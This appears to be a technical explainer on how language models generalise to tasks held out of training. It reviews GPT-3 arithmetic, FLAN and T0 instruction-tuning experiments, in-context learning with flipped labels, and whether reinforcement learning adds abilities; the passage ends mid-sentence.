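# How language models generalise to unseen tasks, and how their capabilities grew from 2022 to 2023

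## What an unseen task is, and how a language model attempts one

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes, for each possible next piece of text, the probability that it follows. Developers train these models on very large bodies of writing, and for most of that training they correct only the model's predictions. Yet the models can translate, write programs, answer exam questions and add numbers, often without anyone having set out to teach them these skills. Researchers call this generalisation. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe it, roughly, as applying knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. They also found little agreement in their field about what good generalisation looks like. For language models, much of the disagreement is about what something must differ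 from to count as new.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average. From the tokens so far, the network calculates each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

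Training changes those numbers so as to reduce the loss, the average error of the predictions. The usual measure is cross-entropy. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, with only the earlier tokens as input. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss on it is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$; if it gave only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Lower is better. After each batch of text the training algorithm nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the loss slightly smaller, and then it does the same with the next batch, for as long as the developers can pay for it.

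(Papers often give the exponential of the loss instead, under the name perplexity. GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old corpus of English newspaper text, was 20.5, a loss of about 3.0. That is as much uncertainty as an even choice among twenty or so words.)

To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Almost any task fits into this loop if it is phrased as text to continue. Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), give the example of the unfinished sentence "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". A good enough predictor has to continue in Swahili. Ordinary text therefore contains many tasks, unlabelled and in no particular order, and a model that lowers its loss on such text gets practice at them whether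 or not anyone planned it.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues pretrained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). About 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, and 22% from web pages the team had collected by following links. The rest came from English Wikipedia and two collections of books.

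Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. That makes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was $6 \times 174.6\text{ billion} \times 300\text{ billion} \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

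Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) explains that developers want it because a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue the text of a user's instructions rather than follow them. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples from many tasks, each phrased as a written instruction with its answer. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviours according to a reward, such as the preferences of human testers. According to *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, pretraining at that time took the vast majority of the compute and gave models most of their core capabilities.

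The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the finished model. Processing a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but if the prompt contains instructions or solved examples, the model may do a task that it would otherwise fail at. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt contains no solved examples in a zero-shot test, one in a one-shot test, and a few in a few-shot test. A few-shot prompt for GPT-3 typically has room for 10 to 100 examples, because the model accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

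A model can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and each step it writes becomes input for later steps, so writing out the steps gives a long problem more computation than answering directly would. Bowman notes that people discovered this use of GPT-3 only several months after its wide release. Developers later trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, and these are called reasoning models.

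Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. One common problem with benchmarks is saturation, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Hupkes and colleagues note that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, were between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 and passed 90 less than a year later. The other common problem is contamination, when test problems or close copies of them appear in the training data.

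### GPT-3's sums and its invented words

Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 for the tests in their paper. They trained eight models of different sizes, each on 300 billion tokens, and gave all of them the same small arithmetic exams. Each exam had 2,000 random problems in the form of questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?". For the two-digit exams the team drew both numbers from 0 to 99, and for the three-digit exams from 0 to 999. The prompt held 50 solved problems, and only an exactly correct answer counted. The few-shot accuracies, in per cent, were these:

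| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 2-digit subtraction | 3-digit addition | 3-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 350 million | 4.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 760 million | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.50 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.90 | 7.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 13.6 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 52.4 | 8.40 | 9.20 |
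| 175 billion | 100.0 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 94.2 |

The last row differs sharply from the others, and arithmetic became a common example in the debate over emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The change looks sudden partly because the last step multiplies the number of parameters by more than thirteen, while each earlier step roughly doubles or triples it.

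GPT-3 could have memorised many of the answers to two-digit addition problems, since only 10,000 such sums exist and its training data included a few hundred billion tokens of web text. Memorisation is less plausible for three-digit addition, which has a million possible sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they would have missed sums laid out in tables or columns, but they would have had to miss a great many for memorisation to explain 80% accuracy. They also noticed that the wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

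Still, GPT-3 was not doing reliable column addition. If it had used the school method with a constant chance of a slip in each column, 80% accuracy on three-digit addition would imply about 75% on four digits and 70% on five. Its actual scores were 25.5% and 9.3%. The comparison is imperfect because a token may hold several digits, so the model's input does not divide neatly into columns. Wei and Bommasani later wrote that GPT-3 could "successfully multiply two-digit numbers", but it got only 29.2% of those products right.

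Performance also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On three-digit addition, the same 175-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty. Fifty solved sums can hardly teach addition from nothing, so they may only show the model which task the tester wants. Brown and colleagues say they could not tell whether the examples taught the model a task or only identified it.

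Their other well-known test used made-up words. The prompt opened with a definition of "whatpu", a small furry animal native to Tanzania, and a human-written sentence about whatpus. The team then added further definitions one at a time, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence for each. For "Burringo", a car with very fast acceleration, it wrote of "a Burringo that my father drives to work every day". For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The past tense is plausible, but the definition gives no reason for the extra h or the "at". The team generated five such completions in one sitting and reported all of them.

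Five examples with no score show that GPT-3 could do this, but not how often. The task is also less novel than it looks, because although the words were new, dictionaries and language courses are full of definitions followed by an example sentence. There is also a trace of copying in GPT-3's sentence for "yalubalu", a vegetable like a big pumpkin. The sentence mentions a trip to Africa, which is not in the definition but is in the human-written sentence about whatpus.

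### Four senses of "unseen"

A claim that a model did an unseen task is incomplete unless it specifies which part of the training lacked the task. Hupkes and colleagues write that for decades researchers mostly asked only that the test items differ from the training items, which they ensured by splitting one collection at random. That was enough when a model had one training set. When a model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, the test data can differ from the data used in either stage, and "unseen" has come to cover at least four situations. Addition in base 10 and in base 9 can illustrate these situations. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and one carries at nine, so 48 + 76 makes 135 instead of 124.

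1. A new instance of a known task. The training text contains plenty of sums but never 48 + 76. The random split tests exactly this. If the text also contained plenty of base-9 sums, then 48 + 76 = 135 would be a new instance in the same sense, and no more remarkable.

2. A new dataset. Somebody else wrote the problems, with other habits of phrasing. A model that has trained on bare sums now gets a story about 48 apples and 76 pears, or a base-9 exercise from a textbook that marks the base with a small subscript. The task has not changed. A model can fail anyway, because it relied on the format.

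3. A kind of task that the developers kept out of fine-tuning. They fine-tune on translation, summaries and quizzes, leave out all arithmetic, and then test addition. FLAN, a Google experiment of 2021 in instruction tuning, used this sense and counted a task as unseen if fine-tuning had included no dataset of its kind. The pretraining text, of course, still contains sums. Base 9 brings out a soft spot in the idea, since fine-tuning might have included ordinary addition and no other bases. Whether base-9 addition then counts as a held-out task or as more of the same depends on whoever drew up the categories.

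4. A task absent from all training text, pretraining included. Ordinary addition has no chance of qualifying. Base-9 addition sounds more exotic, but textbooks explain number bases and programmers write code to convert between them.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who tested models on base-9 addition in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call it "not a novel concept" and do not claim that it was missing from any model's pretraining data. They write a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under conditions $w$. For addition, $x$ is the pair of numbers and $w$ includes the base. A new instance changes $x$, whereas switching to base 9 changes $w$ and keeps the reasoning the same, so a model with a general method of adding should do about as well as before. The models of 2023 mostly did worse on such altered tasks. This framing lets researchers learn something from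 base-9 results without settling whether the model ever met base 9 in training.

It is hard to show that a task is unseen, because one page containing it, among hundreds of billions of tokens of training text, would disprove the claim. When OpenAI built GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, it filtered the training pages to keep only English, yet GPT-2 showed some ability to translate between French and English. Because OpenAI had the training data, it could find that about 10 megabytes of French had got through the filter, so GPT-2 had some French to learn from. Even a search of the data can miss a task that is worded differently, because it matches strings of characters. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 scrambled words to restore, a task so artificial that they thought it unlikely to appear in the pretraining text, but they added "although we cannot confirm this with certainty".

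It is harder for people outside the company to check whether a task is unseen. Bowman wrote in April 2023 that developers no longer generally disclosed the techniques behind their newest models. If the training text is secret, outsiders cannot search it. If the fine-tuning set is secret too, they cannot establish even the weaker claim that developers kept a kind of task out of fine-tuning. They can only argue that the task is so odd, or so recent, that it probably was not in the data. That argument is sometimes quite good, but it is not a check of the data, and it gets weaker as the training text grows.

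### Breadth, depth and four models

Capability can grow in breadth, which is how many kinds of task a model can do, and in depth, which is how hard or how long a task of one kind it can do. GPT-3's depth in addition was limited, with accuracy falling from 100% on two-digit numbers to 9.3% on five-digit numbers. Its breadth included translation, trivia, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, all attempted with a single set of parameters, but there were gaps. It scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Depth can now also be measured by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Breadth is harder to measure because any count of kinds of task depends on where one kind stops and the next begins, which is also a problem with held-out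 tasks.

Much of the early evidence concerns four models, all of them old by the standards of the field:

- GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020), with 175 billion parameters. In its original form it had pretraining only.
- PaLM (Google, April 2022), with 540 billion parameters.
- ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022), a chat product that ran at first on GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3 with fine-tuning for following instructions and holding a conversation.
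- GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023). OpenAI published neither its size nor a description of its training data that would allow a search.

### Recall, recombination or procedure

Suppose one of these models answers 124 to 48 + 76. It may have memorised that line, or one very like it, from the training text. It may instead have learned many smaller regularities, for instance that 8 and 6 give a final 4 and that a number in the forties plus one in the seventies falls between 110 and 130, and combined them for a pair it had never seen. Or training may have built something into the network that works like carrying, column by column, and would give 135 just as readily if the prompt set the base to 9. All three produce the same answer here, but they would produce different results on other problems. Memorised lines don't help with sums that were missing from the training text. Combined regularities should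 work on sums similar to those in the text and fail on less similar ones, while a real procedure should work with both longer numbers and a new base.

The UK government paper of 2023 describes a continuing debate over whether language models rely more on general reasoning or on memorisation combined with simple heuristics. The answer may differ between tasks. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 recognised some tasks from its training and learnt others afresh from the prompt. Each success therefore has to be examined separately to see whether the model is recalling what it has learnt, recombining it, or applying a general procedure.

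## Experiments that withhold kinds of task from fine-tuning

The third sense of "unseen", a kind of task that the developers kept out of fine-tuning, is the easiest to test, because whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses the data. They can leave out every dataset of one kind, fine-tune, and compare the result with the same model before fine-tuning, without first searching the pretraining text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this in the FLAN experiment, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. In most later experiments, researchers either copy this design or dispute it.

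### FLAN and natural language inference

The team started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by kind of task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn its examples into written requests. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that the model had to write a film review, for example, instead of judging whether one was favourable. To test the model on one cluster, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT on the others. "FLAN" is therefore a family of models, each fine-tuned with a different cluster left out.

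Natural language inference makes a good worked case. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The dog chased the postman down the street" implies "An animal was moving", contradicts "The dog slept all day" and leaves open whether the postman was late. When Wei and colleagues withheld the inference datasets they also withheld the paraphrase cluster, since judging whether two sentences mean the same is nearly the same job. The zero-shot accuracies on four of the inference datasets, in per cent, were these (FLAN's are averages over the templates):

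| Dataset | Guessing | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| CB | 33.3 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |

FLAN did better than both of the untuned models on all four. These results should be read cautiously, though, because CB's validation set has only 56 examples, and FLAN's score on it had a standard deviation of almost 15 points across templates. An 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RTE itself scored 92.5% on that dataset, so FLAN still had plenty of room to improve at inference.

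Across all the clusters, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the template that did best on labelled validation examples for each dataset, so the choice of wording drew on a little information about the withheld task. GPT-3 may also have been easier to beat than its published scores suggest. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, later ran what they took to be the same GPT-3 model on RTE with ten different prompts. The published prompt gave 58.8%, while the median of the other nine was about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

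### Which ingredients mattered

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing one factor at a time. In one set of runs they withheld three clusters (inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions answered from memory) and fine-tuned on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the withheld clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the runs don't show which kinds of task caused the improvement. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised average performance by almost 10%. Using more templates per dataset made almost no difference, which surprised the team, because they had written ten for each dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

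"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also tested a model fine-tuned on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions. It averaged 37.3 across four withheld clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. This gap exaggerates the value of instructions, because the test included instructions and the model had not seen any in fine-tuning. A fairer comparison is with a model that was given a short label naming the task and dataset, such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French", in both fine-tuning and the test. That model averaged 47.0. It beat FLAN on natural language inference, 60.2 to 56.2, but the difference came largely from CB, a dataset with only 56 evaluation examples.

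Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters in the same way. Surprisingly, the two largest improved on the withheld tasks, but the three smallest got worse. The researchers suggested that the forty or so fine-tuning tasks used up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

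### T0 and the size threshold

At almost the same time, Sanh and colleagues made T0, which has 11 billion parameters, and a version with 3 billion. Fine-tuning improved both on withheld tasks. If capacity were the explanation, the smaller model should have gained nothing.

T0 is based on T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output. Models like GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT have a single part that reads and continues one stream of text. T5 was also pretrained differently, mostly to fill in pieces cut out of a text, and only a later stage of 100 billion tokens trained it to continue text. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned this model on a collection of prompted datasets and withheld four kinds of task at once: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat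 GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those four kinds, with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

So FLAN's threshold, somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, is not a general rule about how big a model must be, and seems to depend on the training recipe. Sanh and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the difference: their model's pretraining and their more varied prompts. One of their prompts has the user pose as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions can be merged. Using more prompts per dataset helped in their experiments, but not in FLAN's. They left separating the two explanations to others.

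Later work found that even smaller models benefited, at least in the T5 family. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes and found that larger ones consistently did better. But T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 on withheld tasks after fine-tuning on 757 tasks, compared with 30.2 for the untuned 11-billion-parameter version. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 128 tasks scored 48.4, about the same as T5-large, so in this range training on more kinds of task could make up for a smaller model.

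### Scaling up the number of tasks in 2022

Super-NaturalInstructions is a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Its 88 contributors wrote a definition and some solved examples for each task. Wang and colleagues withheld twelve types, which gave them 119 test tasks in English and 35 in other languages. They also removed every training task drawn from the same source dataset as a test task, which left only 757 for the English model. Each test prompt included the task's definition and two solved examples, so the scores are few-shot, unlike FLAN's and T0's main results. The metric is ROUGE-L, which rates from 0 to 100 how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

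The paper's own 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on the 119 withheld English tasks, compared with 45.0 for GPT-3 and 52.1 for InstructGPT. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on human raters' preferences, an approach it also used for ChatGPT. A T5 model fine-tuned on labelled examples of the 119 tasks reached 74.3, a rough upper limit. The comparison with InstructGPT somewhat favours Tk-Instruct, which had been trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test. But InstructGPT may have been trained on some of the withheld tasks, which nobody outside OpenAI could check because its training data was private. In languages other than English, InstructGPT scored only 52.8, while a trivial program that copies the answer from one of the examples in the prompt scored 50.3.

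T0 scored only 32.3 here, two points above the untuned T5, though it had matched or beaten the much larger GPT-3 on most of its own team's datasets. Wang and colleagues suspected that their long definitions differed too much from T0's fine-tuning prompts. T0 also had to write out its answers in this test, whereas its own team's evaluation only compared the probabilities T0 assigned to the answer options. T0 could handle new tasks, but its performance depended heavily on how they were presented.

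In October 2022, Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google applied the FLAN recipe to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM (*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, 2022). They fine-tuned it on about 1,800 tasks and reported that the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, beat plain PaLM by an average of 9.4% on benchmarks they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

### New abilities, or easier access to old ones

All these experiments are limited because the withheld task may be common in the pretraining text. Sanh and colleagues point to websites that contain only trivia questions and their answers, which is the same material one would use to train a model on that task. They suspect that pretraining contains many tasks in this explicit form, and that this explains much of what untuned models can do. Contamination checks, like those the FLAN and T0 teams ran, can show that the test items were absent from pretraining,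 but they can't rule out other examples of the same kind of task.

This leaves two possible explanations for FLAN's success. Fine-tuning on many tasks may teach the model something new that carries over to the withheld ones. Or the model may already have been able to do the withheld tasks after pretraining, and fine-tuning only made it respond to a plain request for them.

The small amount of fine-tuning is one good reason to favour the second reading. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens in all, which is roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in its pretraining collection. Wang and colleagues found that using more than 64 examples of each training task brought no further gain on withheld tasks. A model is unlikely to learn to translate or reason from so little data, but it could plausibly learn what a request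 looks like.

Translation is the clearest case. Untuned LaMDA-PT scored 11.2 on English to French with no examples in the prompt, on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. With five examples in the prompt it scored 31.5. FLAN, with no examples, scored 32.9. The five examples changed no parameters, so nearly all of the ability that FLAN displayed must have been in the untuned model already. (Some researchers make the related claim that abilities which seem to emerge in larger models are really in-context learning.)

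FLAN's failures fit this reading too. Some commonsense and pronoun tasks take the form of an unfinished sentence or passage with several possible endings. Pretraining already prepares a model for this, so an instruction adds nothing that the model lacks. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such datasets. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short passage, LaMDA-PT scored 57.0 and FLAN scored 56.4. T0 illustrates the point even better, because the same model scored a median of 33.65% on HellaSwag with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% when its developers removed them. But StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, does not fit the pattern. FLAN improved on it from 79.5 to 92.2, and it is hard to see why an instruction would help there and not on HellaSwag.

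More recent evidence comes from Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. Instruction tuning normally corrects a model only on the tokens of the answer. They gave the prompt and the answer separate weights, so that, leaving out the averaging, the loss becomes

$$L = -\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) \; - \; \lambda_r \sum_{\text{answer}} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

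The usual practice is $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. The experiments covered 35 combinations on each of five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used three sets of training data. Some runs had $\lambda_r = 0$, so the loss came only from predicting the users' requests. In many of these cases, but not all, the model still became better at following instructions. A model can't learn how to do a task from requests alone unless it already has most of what the task needs.

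The second reading, that the ability was there before fine-tuning, is harder to reconcile with the results on inference. On the first round of ANLI, LaMDA-PT scored 39.6 without examples in the prompt and 39.0 with five, while FLAN scored 47.7 with none. If LaMDA-PT already had the ability, giving it examples, the usual way to draw it out, didn't work. Wei and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, a more powerful method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns ten artificial "words" to put before the input. With these learned from the full RTE training set, LaMDA-PT reached 82.0%, so it already had much of what inference needs. But FLAN reached 91.7% with the same treatment, although its own fine-tuning had included no inference, so it had learned something from the other tasks that prompt tuning alone did not supply.

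Wang and colleagues' models were still improving at 757 fine-tuning tasks, with performance rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. This is some evidence against the view that fine-tuning only gives a model access to abilities it already has, since a handful of tasks should be enough to teach it what a request looks like. That view could still be right if requests come in many forms and the model has to learn them all, and there is some support for this. Models fine-tuned on tasks with two solved examples but no definition scored 49.3 when tested in that format, but only 22.4 when tested with a definition and no examples. This makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities or gives access to old ones, because learning to use a written definition is both a new ability and a way of using old ones.

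### Reinforcement learning on one kind of task

The same question arose with reasoning models. Their developers reward them for correct answers, often in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Does a model that gets better at competition mathematics this way also get better at tasks it wasn't rewarded for?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, published in April 2026, set up a controlled comparison. They took two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained two copies of each on the same mathematics problems. One copy received supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a teacher model's full worked solutions. The other received reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The accuracies, in per cent, were these (only MATH500 is mathematics):

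| Test | Qwen3-4B base | supervised | reinforcement | Qwen2.5-7B base | supervised | reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
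| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics damaged other skills, sometimes badly, while reinforcement learning mostly left them intact and often improved them. Chu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues had both reported the same contrast in 2025, and Huan and colleagues had linked it to supervised fine-tuning shifting a model's internal activity and outputs more than reinforcement learning does.

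"Reinforcement learning generalises" somewhat overstates the results in the table, however. Outside mathematics, the smaller model gained 30 points on CommonsenseQA and 11 on SciQ, but all other improvements were under five points, and there was one small loss. The 30-point gain is suspicious because Qwen3-4B-Base started at 20.1%, which is what guessing would give on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, while the other base model scored 77.6%. Qwen3-4B-Base probably had the everyday knowledge but was failing to turn it into an answer.

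Shi and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models using a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activity of several models using one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features found almost entirely in the fine-tuned model, most of them early in training. Reinforcement learning produced few such features and mainly changed the strength of features the base model already had.

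They then collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the second model on those questions. They found 50 features common to all five non-mathematical tests in the smaller pair of models, and 16 in the larger pair. When they switched these features off in the reinforcement-trained models, the models got 14% to 46% of these questions wrong. When they turned the features up in the base models, the models correctly answered 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions they had previously got wrong. The effects were in the same direction on two further tests that had not been used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning activates it, which agrees with the second reading of FLAN.

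I put less weight on the lower half of those ranges. The base models got none of these questions right, so any change to their answers could only raise the score, and random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Several of the gains are no larger than that. The gains on SciQ, 38% and 55.6%, are harder to explain by guessing.

Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacked is still in dispute, and much of the argument is about how many attempts the base model should get. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

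$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.02$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 2% with one attempt and 99.4% with 256. Training that raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.6 therefore looks like a new ability if each model gets one attempt, but makes almost no difference if each gets 256. Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had many. On this evidence, training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and had slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve at all.

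Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied, in effect, that the training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They reported that it solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. A finite number of failures cannot prove that $p$ was zero, because a success rate of one in a million would look the same. The difference hardly matters to users, who are unlikely to see an answer that turns up once in a million attempts.

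## Experiments on learning from examples in the prompt

Including fifty solved problems in the prompt more than doubled GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, but Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the model learned the task from the examples or only used them to recognise a task it had already learned in training. Researchers have since tried to distinguish these possibilities by altering the examples given to large models, and by controlling every task used to train very small ones.

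### Wrong answers in the prompt

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models learn a task from solved examples, in which case wrong solutions should ruin their performance. The study used six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples. The team compared prompts in which every example had its correct label with prompts in which it had drawn the labels at random, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative".

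Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model chose the most probable label for each input, which is the usual method. Prompts that listed only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples. These results suggest that the examples mainly show the model what sort of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, while the rule that connects inputs with labels comes from pretraining. Min and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may not work on a task whose rule the model has not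 already learned in pretraining.

Random labels had some large effects that don't show in the averages. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Some of the models were also hardly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels couldn't make them much worse. Random labels are also a mild form of interference, because with two possible labels about half of them are correct by chance, and the examples don't point consistently to any other rule.

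Reversed labels do point to another rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt but scored the models against the true labels. A model that follows the examples therefore scores below 50%, while one that ignores them keeps its original score. On six two-label datasets, with 16 examples per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%. PaLM fell as low as 31%. None of the four sizes of GPT-3 fell clearly below chance, which fits the earlier result, since GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues had tested.

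Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale. But parameter count can't be the whole explanation. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models, which are much smaller than GPT-3, also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. This is a weaker result than accuracy falling below 50%, but it means the models were using the labels.

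Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not score worse than random guessing even when every label was wrong, so its tuning seems to have tied "positive" and "negative" more firmly to their ordinary meanings. Text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family, readily followed flipped labels, so not every kind of tuning has this effect.

The Google team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the model could not rely on what the labels mean. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On RTE, the inference dataset from the FLAN experiment, PaLM's accuracy was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

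So large models do learn something from the examples, but the task is not very new to them. A model that can already tell favourable reviews from hostile ones only has to attach new names to the two groups. Jerry Wei and colleagues avoided this weakness in one test, where a hidden linear rule divided lists of 16 random integers into two classes. After 32 examples, the largest Codex model, a relative of GPT-3 for writing code, beat guessing by 19 points, and smaller ones beat it by at most 9. With only 100 test items, 9 points is less than two standard errors. The best model could therefore learn an arbitrary rule from its prompt, but not very well.

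### The prompt as evidence about the task

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. They picture the pretraining text as the product of many hidden tasks, some commoner than others. During pretraining the model learns what text each task produces and how common the task is. When it processes a prompt, it in effect works out which of these tasks probably produced the examples, and then answers accordingly. For a new input $x$ and $N$ examples $(x_n, y_n)$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

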